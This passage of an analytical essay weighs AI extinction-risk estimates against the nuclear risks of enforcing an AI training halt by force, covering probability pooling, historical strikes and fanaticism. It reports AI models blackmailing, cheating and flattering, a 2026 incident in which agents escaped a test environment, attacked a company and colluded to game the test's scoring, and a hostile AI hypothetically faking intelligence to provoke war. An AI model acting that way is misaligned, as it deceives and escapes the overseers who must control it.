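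Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who had many children, yet humans invented contraception and ice cream, so training an AI to be helpful may also produce strange goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every weight in the model directly, which they consider closer to how a brain learns, and they expect this to give developers much more control over the result. Their company, Mechanize, has an interest in the question, but the difference they describe is real. It weakens the analogy but doesn't show that training gives developers enough control.

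Barnett and his colleagues also object that the theory makes no testable predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as signs of alien drives, but discount friendly behaviour because companies trained the models to show it. If friendly behaviour is just as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, it isn't evidence of either. Likewise, bad behaviour supports the theory only if the theory makes it more likely than rival theories do. Barnett and his colleagues say it doesn't, since blackmail and flattery are familiar human faults. S.K., a forum user who annotated their essay, counters that one version of ChatGPT developed a fixation on spirals, which hardly looks human.

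Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the same objection about falsifiability in the Scripps News story, and the computer scientist and biologist Eric Xing objects to the lack of physical detail. Designing a lethal virus is only a start, he says, because someone must also make it in the right order and under the right conditions, and existing controls on supplies make that difficult. Soares thinks the details don't matter because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. People can predict that a chess program will beat them without predicting its moves, but they base that prediction on a long record of games, and there is no record of conflicts with a superintelligence.

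The reviewer who arrived at 2.6% divided the path to doom into five steps, with roughly a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to align it, 30% that harder work on the problem also fails, about 50% that no near-miss frightens governments into a ban, and 80% that the AI could then succeed. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and they multiply to about 3%. Estimates of 90% at every step would give 59%. Yudkowsky and Soares take the first step as given, but they would need almost 99.9% on each of the other four to reach 99.5%.

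This is a good test of near certainty but weaker evidence for low estimates. Dividing almost any event into enough steps can make it look unlikely, and someone who is too hopeful about one step is probably too hopeful about the others.

### Does it matter if nobody can be certain?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for tests by arguing that engineers can test alignment methods only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must still work once it is strong enough, when a single failure would leave no chance to try again. S.K. adds that no current model could survive without people, so the fact that it hasn't attacked them is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do.

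Barnett and his colleagues doubt that the line between weak and strong AIs is so sharp. They expect a long middle period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. Developers could find and correct faults during that time.

An incident in July 2026 offers some support to both sides. During a security test, OpenAI agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and outwit it, according to SMARTmania. Yudkowsky's theory would lead people to expect agents to ignore limits in pursuit of a narrow goal, as these did. But people discovered and investigated the attack, and nobody died, so it was also the sort of correctable failure that Barnett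 expects.

If the first serious AI failure would cause human extinction, the lack of past failures is weak evidence of safety. This undermines confidence in a low estimate of doom, but it gives no reason to choose 99.5%. Someone with neither a record of failures nor a tested theory should be unsure, which usually means an estimate well away from both 0% and 100%.

Supporters of a halt can fairly say that they do not need certainty. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10% risk, S.K. would not build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of genocide, and Kraus writes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. These are persuasive reasons not to build superintelligence. But when enforcing a halt also risks killing billions, the size of the estimate matters, because no policy can avert more risk than there is.

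### Pooling a high estimate with a low one

Suppose a government gives 10% weight to an adviser who puts the danger at 95%, and 90% weight to one who puts it at 5%. The simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%

Another way is to average the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The natural logarithms of these odds are 2.94 and −2.94, and their weighted average is

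0.1 × 2.94 + 0.9 × (−2.94) ≈ −2.36

Converting this back gives odds of about 0.095 to 1, or a probability of just under 9%.

Suppose a pledge to strike nuclear-armed states would cut the probability of AI extinction by a tenth, whatever that probability is. The next table shows the break-even risk for a war that kills 5 billion people and has a 1% chance of leaving no survivors. The last column counts 10¹⁴ future lives at full weight.

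| Estimate of the danger | Extinction risk averted | Break-even risk, present lives only | Break-even risk, future lives too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points | 50 points |
| Just under 9% (log odds) | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 86 points |
| 14% (probabilities) | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | above 100 points |
| 95% | 9.5 points | 16 points | above 100 points |

The choice of method changes the result by a factor of 1.6. That could change the conclusion for someone who counts only present lives and thinks the pledge would add about two percentage points of nuclear risk. If future lives count in full, both methods justify far more nuclear risk than most supporters of the policy expect it to cause.

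The methods differ more when the low estimate is very low. If the second adviser says 0.5% instead of 5%, the average of the probabilities falls only to 10%, because the first adviser's estimate still contributes 9.5 points. Averaging the log odds gives about 1%.

The right method depends on what the weights mean. If the government thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimist's account is correct and a 90% chance that the optimist's is, the laws of probability require the simple average. If both advisers hold part of the evidence and neither account is simply true or false, averaging the log odds is often better, and it has tended to do well on forecasting questions whose answers later became known. But a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero regardless of the others, and in the 2023 survey some AI researchers answered 0% and others 100%. The simple average seems the better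 choice here, because Yudkowsky and his critics mostly share the same evidence and disagree about which account of it is true.

In the simple average, 9.5 of the 14 points come from the small chance that the pessimist is right. The value of enforcement therefore depends heavily on what it would achieve in the pessimist's world, where alignment is extremely hard and a delay might only postpone extinction. If the pledge removes a tenth of the danger in the optimist's world but only a fiftieth in the pessimist's, it averts about 0.6 points rather than 1.4, and the break-even risk for present lives falls from 2.3 points to about 1.1. A government should work out how much risk the policy averts under each account before taking the average.

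### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate of 99.5% is what follows if Yudkowsky's argument is sound. The probability a reader should use also depends on how likely it is to be sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this correction in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

P(doom) = P(doom if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(doom if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

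Suppose a reader thinks the argument is 30% likely to be sound, and would put the danger at 5% without it. Their overall estimate is then 0.3 × 99.5% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 33%. If the argument is flawed, AI could still be dangerous, so the reader falls back on their 5% estimate rather than zero.

Ord and his colleagues were mainly concerned with reassuring calculations, such as physicists' arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. If a calculation gives a chance of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, nearly all the risk comes from the possible mistake. Low estimates of AI risk have the same problem. If there is a 5% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning missed something, and the real danger in that case is 20%, their estimate rises from 0.38% to about 1.4%, nearly four times as high. Similarly, if there is a 10%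 chance that the five-step reviewer's whole outlook is too optimistic, and each step in that case deserves 90%, the reviewer's estimate rises from 2.6% to about 8%.

So the correction raises low estimates and lowers high ones. With these illustrative figures, the range narrows from 0.38%–99.5% to roughly 1%–33%. Anyone who counts only present lives could still reach either verdict within the narrower range, but the range excludes the near certainty that Yudkowsky's most extreme examples depend on.

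The possibility that an estimate is mistaken also matters for nuclear risk, where supporters of enforcement may be the ones with a reassuring calculation. Suppose analysts conclude that bombing a datacentre carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear war. If there is a 5% chance that they have misread the other side, and the risk is then 10%, the overall risk is about 0.6%, six times their estimate. Anyone who doubts Yudkowsky's argument about AI because it is untested should be at least as doubtful of a precise forecast of how a nuclear power would respond to an unprecedented attack.

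### When the most alarmed actor decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described another source of error in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the step's value.

Imagine nine states, as many as now have nuclear weapons, each judging whether to bomb a certain datacentre. Bombing it would in fact do more harm than good, and each state has a 16% chance of concluding the opposite. If the states make their mistakes independently and any one of them can act alone, the chance that at least one bombs the site is 79%. If at least five of the nine must agree, that chance falls below 1%.

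The curse also affects AI development. Any company with enough chips can try to build superintelligence without asking the others, so the least worried developer decides how much risk everyone runs. This is one of the better arguments for a worldwide halt, and even people with a modest p(doom) can accept it.

A coalition that acts only on broad agreement largely avoids the curse, at least in this simple model. Requiring unanimity, however, would block too many justified strikes. If a strike would do more good than harm, and each of the nine states had an 84% chance of recognizing this, all nine would agree only 21% of the time. A majority rule would prevent most mistaken strikes while still allowing most justified ones.

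But this protection depends on the states making their mistakes independently. In 2002 the American and British governments both wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, relying partly on the same informants. Governments that read the same surveys, consult the same few experts and share satellite pictures of the same building could all be wrong together, so nine votes may be worth little more than one. It would help if some members of the coalition gathered their own intelligence and employed sceptics to examine it.

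Agreement must also cover the decision to use force, as well as the decision to adopt the treaty. Scher and colleagues want a broad coalition to adopt their treaty, but Article XII lets a single member state use force. If each member has the final say on whether the article's conditions are met, the most alarmed member decides when to strike, and the unilateralist's curse applies again. Requiring a vote before any attack on a nuclear-armed state would remove most of this problem, but it would also slow action.

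### Does uncertainty favour restraint?

Supporters and critics of enforcement both appeal to caution. Supporters say that when nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, governments should prevent the outcome humanity can't undo, while critics say governments shouldn't risk a war over a guess. Billions of deaths in a nuclear war would also be irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't decide between the two policies. Extinction does remove any chance to recover or learn from the mistake, but a calculation that counts future lives already includes that loss, so adding irreversibility as a further reason would count it twice.

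A better argument for restraint is that governments might learn more. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance that the danger is 95% and a 90% chance that it is 5%, and a pledge removes a tenth of the danger. Suppose we count only present lives and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people.

If the pledge adds three points of nuclear risk, it causes 150 million expected deaths and prevents 116 million, so governments should not make it now. If they could wait until evidence showed which estimate was right, and make the pledge only if the danger was 95%, they would prevent a net 64 million or so expected deaths. If the pledge adds only one point, making it now prevents a net 66 million expected deaths, and waiting prevents 74 million provided the evidence always comes in time. In that case, waiting is worse if the evidence has more than about a 10% chance of coming too late.

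The value of waiting depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive and on whether anyone would recognise the evidence. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). If he is right, a government that waits a few years may wait too long. The median dates in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, 2042 or 2098 depending on the question, would leave much more time. But those answers are from 2024, and the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was five years earlier than in the previous round.

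People also disagree about whether the evidence will be clear. Kraus expects visible disruption before superintelligence, which could prompt governments to act, and the reviewer with the five steps expects near-misses worse than Chernobyl. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responds badly to shocks, and that good results from weaker systems would be little evidence about stronger ones. If they are right, the most useful evidence may never come. Even so, expecting no further evidence gives a government no reason to treat a 14% estimate as if it were 95%.

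Some steps are also easier to reverse than others. Governments can lift a halt on training, and they can locate chips and set up inspections without deciding whether they would ever bomb a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues warn that these steps become harder with delay, because chips spread, more suppliers learn to make them and AI may start to speed up its own development. That is a reason to start monitoring early, even if the estimated danger is fairly low. But a government that pledges to strike and then learns that the danger was small may find it hard to back down without weakening its other threats.

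## Would accepting nuclear risk lower the risk of extinction?

A pledge to bomb datacentres lowers the risk of extinction only if it persuades somebody to stop training AI, or if the bombing stops the training for long enough to matter. The pledge can raise the risk of nuclear war whether or not it works. Both effects depend heavily on who owns the datacentre.

### The case against threatening a nuclear power

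An online critic of the TIME article argued against threatening nuclear-armed states by imagining the United States as the target. In this scenario, Xi Jinping declares AI an imminent threat to humanity, gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatens to bomb datacentres in Silicon Valley if it doesn't. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would invite more ultimatums from China and other countries. The critic thought they would more likely speed up their AI research in the hope of finding a defence against nuclear weapons, cut corners on safety, and move their datacentres out of reach of airstrikes.

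When the six months ran out, China would have to either back down, which would leave American research faster and better hidden than before, or attack, which could start a nuclear war. The critic thinks neither outcome would lower the risk of extinction, and that the risk might even rise because the threat would have made everyone more desperate.

The critic also argues that if most governments feared AI enough to make such a threat and risk nuclear war, they could spend billions or trillions on alignment and put many times more people to work on it. They could also impose sanctions on a country that refused to stop, cut its internet connections and block its supply of chips. Most people would put p(doom) lower in that world than in this one.

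That matters for the calculation because p₀ has to describe a world that could adopt the policy. Someone who puts the danger at 30% today might put it at 10% once governments were that alarmed, and a pledge that removed a tenth of the danger would then lower the risk by one percentage point rather than three. Yudkowsky expects alignment to take decades, so he would probably lower his estimate by less.

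The critic also worried that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. An AI that wanted to be rid of humanity might welcome a nuclear war if it could survive one. If governments had promised to bomb any large GPU cluster outside the agreement, the AI would only have to convince them that one existed in Russia, much as false intelligence convinced governments that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

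Something similar has already happened without a hostile AI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Boarding one ship would not necessarily have started a war, so the title overstates what happened, but the case shows that a language model's errors can reach people who command warships. The alliance would have more time to check than a navy chasing a ship, because a large datacentre takes months to build and draws enough power to be hard to hide. I therefore think this argument supports a modest increase in the estimated chance of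 a mistaken strike.

The critic's remaining objection was moral. If Uganda trained an AI to find a cure for a disease, other countries would order it to stop under a treaty it had never signed, and bomb it if it refused. This changes neither number, but it is awkward for the plan that force carries the least nuclear risk against the countries least able to defend themselves.

### What defenders of the plan reply

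In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China have all stopped AI training, so Russia faces a rule that the three already obey rather than a threat from a single superpower. Accepting a limit that its rivals share would be easier for Russia than surrendering to one of them, and would give it less reason to fear further demands. The critic anticipated this reply and answered that if a nuclear-armed country refuses to sign and ignores negotiations, the alliance would again be issuing an ultimatum. The critic is right about that, but a broad alliance makes that outcome less likely.

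However, a broad alliance also raises the reward for staying out. Arms control has the same problem. If two countries have agreed on 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, not much changes, but if everyone has agreed on zero, a country with 800 could dominate the rest. A country that alone possessed superintelligence might expect a similar advantage, and AI is also worth a great deal of money. Defenders reply that nobody can dominate the world with a machine that kills its owner, but this persuades only governments that believe superintelligence would do so. Root (2026) uses a game-theory model of the race to AGI in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and suggests that dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

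Yudkowsky's argument for announcing red lines early is sound if the allies would strike, because early warning reduces the risk from a misunderstanding. If they are undecided, the announcement can make a strike more likely, because they would lose credibility by backing down.

The line also has to be clear. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is precise, but outsiders cannot easily count the operations inside a foreign datacentre, and a government could exceed the limit in small steps.

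Defenders add that sanctions and diplomacy would come first, so strikes would be rare. This is a good reply to the complaint that an alarmed world has better options, since the plan uses those options. But it also means the strikes would achieve less, because they only add to whatever sanctions have already done.

The critic's figure of less than 1% is probably too low for this kind of pressure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines a forecast by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang that great powers will sabotage any rival that races to superintelligence. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur, and divides the forecast into three steps:

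- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70%).
- Given that, China acts, with anything from cyberattacks to missile strikes, and delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that sabotage and threats slow AI by six months or more.

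Delaney's 60% for the last step is more than sixty times the critic's estimate, partly because they imagine different events. The critic imagines China simply issuing an ultimatum. In Delaney's scenario, China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leave time for a deal, and would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. Each figure is one person's judgement, but it is plausible that China's method would affect the odds.

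The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports both of them up to a point. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles under an American blockade and the threat of invasion, so a nuclear power can yield. But President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) quotes a description of the American advisers in which the hawks wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, and the doves wanted whatever kept the risk of nuclear war lowest, even if it was less effective. A decision about datacentres needs estimates of both the chance of success and the risk of nuclear war.

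### What happened when states bombed a rival's programme

Governments have attacked, or planned to attack, several foreign nuclear programmes in order to stop a danger that had not yet arrived.

| Date | Attack or plan | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme | No | No attack; China tested its first bomb in October 1964 |
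| 1969 | The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear programme | Yes, a small number | No attack; China kept its weapons and agreed to border talks |
| 1981 | Israel bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor | No | Iraq lost the reactor and expanded a secret programme |
| 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor in Syria | No | Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025; attacks resumed in 2026 | No | Heavy damage, Iranian missile attacks in reply, and a second round of strikes |

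The only nuclear-armed country in the table is China in 1969, and the Soviet Union did not attack its nuclear sites. The two countries had fought on their border that year, and a Soviet official had asked an American one how Washington would react to such an attack. The threat helped bring China into negotiations, but China did not give up any weapons, which would have been the closer parallel to giving up a datacentre.

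The United States never carried out even its earlier plan to strike China, which did not yet have a bomb. American officials expected a strike to delay China's bomb by only a few years, and they did not think a nuclear China would be dangerous enough to justify one. A government that believed a datacentre might kill everyone would judge the danger very differently.

Yudkowsky relies on the case of Iraq, arguing that without the 1981 raid it might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The raid did remove one route to a bomb, but Iraq then put far more people and money into a hidden effort to enrich uranium. International inspectors missed that effort throughout the 1980s, and it was exposed and ended only after Iraq lost a war in 1991. So the strike seems to have delayed Iraq's weapons programme while making it harder to detect, as the critic of the TIME article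 would expect.

Israel's raid on Syria is the clearest success, but it does not fit the advice to announce red lines in advance. Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for over ten years, and the Syrian government denied that the building was a reactor, so President Assad could let the matter drop without admitting a humiliation. A leader cannot do that when a strike carries out a public threat.

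The attacks on Iran caused much more damage than either Israeli raid. But after the 2025 strikes, inspectors could no longer account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, and the bombers returned in 2026, which suggests that the first campaign had not solved the problem. The bombing destroyed buildings, but Iran kept its trained people and could make its own centrifuges.

Datacentres are better targets in one way. Few countries can make advanced chips, so a small state that lost its GPUs could not replace them if the alliance controlled the supply. But a state can copy a trained model's weights to another country before an attack, and airstrikes can't destroy knowledge of a training method. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect force to slow AI but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers advance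 without big datacentres. A great power could also put its datacentres underground or spread a training run over many sites, though Delaney thinks this would take a lot of time and money, which would itself delay development.

None of this shows how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its own territory, but there is some evidence outside the table. India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2019 and again in 2025, and Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones in 2025. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons, so a conventional strike on a datacentre would not necessarily start a nuclear war. But India and Ukraine chose their targets partly to avoid provoking a nuclear response. A government might value a datacentre more than a few aircraft if it believed the datacentre would determine who controls the future.

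### The yearly risk without any enforcement

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough baseline. It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Spread evenly over 21 years, the risk is about 0.24% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Over the thirty years that Yudkowsky had in mind for a halt, the same annual rates give about 7% and 1.4%.

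The 2022 forecasting tournament covered much larger wars. Its median forecasts work out to about 0.1% a year for the nuclear specialists and 0.05% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave nearly the same yearly rate for a war that kills 10 million people as for one that kills 800 million, although the smaller war must be more likely. Different people answered the two surveys, and the mismatch shows how rough such figures are.

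A serious crisis can temporarily raise the risk of nuclear war well above the average. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from the autumn of 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of that within a year at 16%, and the chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine at 1.6%. Good Judgment, another forecasting organisation, gave 5% for a nuclear detonation in Ukraine. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at 17%.

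Samotsvety's 1.6% is about seven times the experts' yearly baseline and about thirty times the superforecasters', though a war that spread beyond Ukraine might still kill fewer than 10 million people. Its two figures imply that the first use of a nuclear weapon would have had about a one-in-ten chance of leading to a wider nuclear war. An allied bombing of a Russian datacentre would be a more direct clash between nuclear powers than anything in the Ukraine war so far, so 1.6% looks low for the year after such a strike.

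### Would a race be more dangerous than a halt?

The baseline risk of nuclear war could also rise if nobody stops developing advanced AI. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects some of its weapons to survive an attack and strike back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how advanced AI could weaken deterrence by helping a country find the other side's submarines and mobile missiles, and how autonomous weapons could attack the systems that carry launch orders. Even a government that wrongly believed a rival had such abilities might fire early, before it lost the chance. AI advice could also speed up military decisions and leave people less time to notice a mistake, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that it might make decisions more rational.

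Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rivals can count missiles but not AI capability, so two countries might each conclude that they would win a war. A weaker state that felt it was falling behind might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which partly automated those decisions, is a precedent. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would also worsen a dangerous dispute between the United States and China.

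In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could defeat attempts to disarm them with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney expects that dozens of warheads would probably survive such an attempt. But a country's mistaken fear of losing its deterrent can still be dangerous.

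People who want an enforced halt can therefore argue that it would lower nuclear risk overall. If a race raised the yearly nuclear risk by half, ending it would remove about 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points of risk over thirty years, depending on the baseline estimate. That reduction would be larger than the risk added by a few strikes on small countries.

However, most of this reduction in risk would come from the agreement between the United States and China, and a peaceful agreement would achieve it too. The reduction supports a willingness to use force only if the agreement would otherwise collapse. It would also mostly disappear if the United States or China refused to join, because the race would continue with threats of airstrikes added. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with a system in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and say they cannot determine which carries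 the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

They are particularly worried that if companies and governments protect their datacentres so well that cyberattacks and covert sabotage fail, missiles will be the only threat left. A country might then fire at a datacentre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced system there. For people who favour such a system, Delaney therefore suggests building datacentres far from cities and military bases, and leaving them open enough for a cyberattack to work. Leaving them open conflicts with the usual aim of protecting model weights from theft.

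Rendall and his colleagues doubt that any state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over AI, because superintelligence does not exist yet, politicians may dismiss it as science fiction, and going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity is hard to imagine. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash built a framework for judging when AI would tempt states into a preventive strike. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rates the probability of war as low in absolute terms, and finds an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent one.

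If these doubts are right, they lower both numbers. A race would cause fewer wars, so a halt would have less nuclear risk to remove. Threats against a great power would also be less believable, so they would cause fewer wars and stop fewer datacentres. The governments in Yudkowsky's alliance might carry out threats that present governments would not, because they would believe that large training runs might kill them. But the threats would work only if the target was convinced that they believed this.

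*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. This could make escalation less likely, but it could also give up some control over a country determined not to cooperate.

### Ranges for a small state and for a great power

The figures below all assume that p(doom) is 10% without a halt and 2% with a halt that holds until people can build superintelligence safely. A successful breakout therefore raises p(doom) by 8 percentage points. The other inputs are all judgements about how a halt whose members are willing to use force compares with one that relies on inspections and sanctions alone.

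The first case is a small state without nuclear weapons, with the United States and China both inside the coalition. The chance that such a state would evade sanctions and build a dangerous datacentre during the halt might be 10% to 40%. The low end reflects how few countries can obtain the chips, and the high end how much cheaper training is likely to become. Force might prevent 30% to 80% of those breakouts. The low end reflects the experience of Iraq and Iran, and the high end the difficulty of replacing chips. Multiplying these ranges by the 8 points of extinction risk at stake gives a reduction of about 0.2 to 2.6 points.

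To estimate the added nuclear risk, suppose the coalition bombs every such datacentre. Since 1945, nuclear powers have bombed or invaded many countries without nuclear weapons, including Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Serbia. None of those wars became nuclear, but some came worryingly close, and a small state may have a nuclear-armed protector. The chance that a strike leads to nuclear war seems to be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. The added nuclear risk is then 0.01 to 0.4 percentage points, before subtracting any benefit from calmer relations between the great powers.

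A great power that refuses to join needs a different calculation, because it would certainly go on building. Suppose the threat stops it for good with a probability of between 1%, close to the critic's estimate of compliance, and 25%, Delaney's overall figure. The upper figure is generous, since Delaney counts a delay of six months as success. When the threat fails, the country may hurry and hide its work, which could raise the danger from 10% to 11%. The extinction risk averted is 8 points when the threat works and minus 1 point when it fails:

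8 × (chance it works) − 1 × (chance it fails)

If the threat has a 1% chance of working, it raises the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. If it has a 25% chance, it lowers the risk by about 1.3 points. The threat has to work more than one time in nine to lower the risk at all. If failure does no extra harm, the reduction at 25% is 2 points.

The chance that the alliance would carry out its threat might be 5% to 50%. The low figure reflects doubt that states would attack a nuclear rival over AI, and the high one assumes an alliance as convinced of the danger as Yudkowsky is. The chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war might be 2% to 30%. The Indian and Ukrainian attacks support the lower end, and the value of the target supports the upper. Multiplying the two ranges gives an added nuclear risk of 0.1 to 15 percentage points.

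| | Small state, with the United States and China in the coalition | Great power that refuses to join |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk averted | 0.2 to 2.6 points | −0.9 to 2 points |
| Added nuclear risk | 0.01 to 0.4 points | 0.1 to 15 points |

The gains in the first row would roughly halve for someone who puts p(doom) at 5%. They could be several times larger for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, if the halt allowed enough time to solve the problem.

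In the small-state case, the chance of a breakout affects both rows equally, so it hardly matters for the comparison. Using force against an attempted breakout averts at least 2.4 percentage points of extinction risk and adds at most 1 point of nuclear risk. If only present lives count and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, averting 0.6 points of extinction risk would be enough to offset that 1 point.

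The great-power case depends mostly on how often threats work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the alliance strikes and a 10% chance that a strike leads to nuclear war, which adds 2 percentage points of nuclear risk. For someone who counts only present lives, the threat must then reduce extinction risk by 1.2 points, so it would have to succeed about a quarter of the time, which is at the top of the range. If the war killed 2.6 billion people instead of 5 billion, the threat would have to succeed about 18% of the time. For someone who counts 10¹⁴ future lives in full, it would have to succeed only slightly more than one time in nine, the rate at which it stops making extinction more likely. In none of the precedents did a nuclear power give up a programme of this kind under threat of attack, so it is hard to be confident that threats would work even that often.

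## Is the argument fanatical, and do other decision rules agree with it?

Someone who maximizes expected value and counts every future life in full can accept a large risk of nuclear war in return for a very small cut in the risk of extinction. Many philosophers distrust expected value because, when the stakes are vast enough, it lets a minute chance outweigh things that are certain to happen. They call the willingness to accept such trade-offs fanaticism. If the case for enforcing a halt depends on fanaticism, a reader could reject it without disputing any estimate of the danger from AI.

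### How tiny chances come to dominate

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite amount of good *v*, there is some larger finite amount *V* such that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain.

Maximizing expected value leads to this view whenever value has no upper limit. The gamble is worth ε × *V*, and *V* can grow until the product exceeds *v*. If ε is one in a trillion, any *V* greater than a trillion times *v* is enough.

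The standard illustration of fanaticism is *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009). An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims magical powers and promises extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet. Earlier he had refused an offer of 20,000 livres because he found larger promises harder to believe, but that defence works only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows.

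Yudkowsky himself named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger in his version threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. This is closer to the argument about AI, in which people also make a sacrifice to prevent an enormous loss. Someone who is fanatical about losses would accept any certain disaster, including a nuclear war, to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one.

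### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) describes a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap seems worth making, because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

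The same reasoning applies to losses. A 99.9% chance of losing ten million lives seems worse than losing one million for certain, a chance slightly below 99.9% of losing a hundred million seems worse still, and so on. Anyone who agrees at every step has to prefer the certain loss of a million lives to some tiny chance of a large enough loss.

Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the last ticket, which they call recklessness and which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. The second is to refuse some swap along the way, however much the devil adds to the prize, which they call timidity. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They mostly set this option aside, and few policy advisers would want to rely on it.

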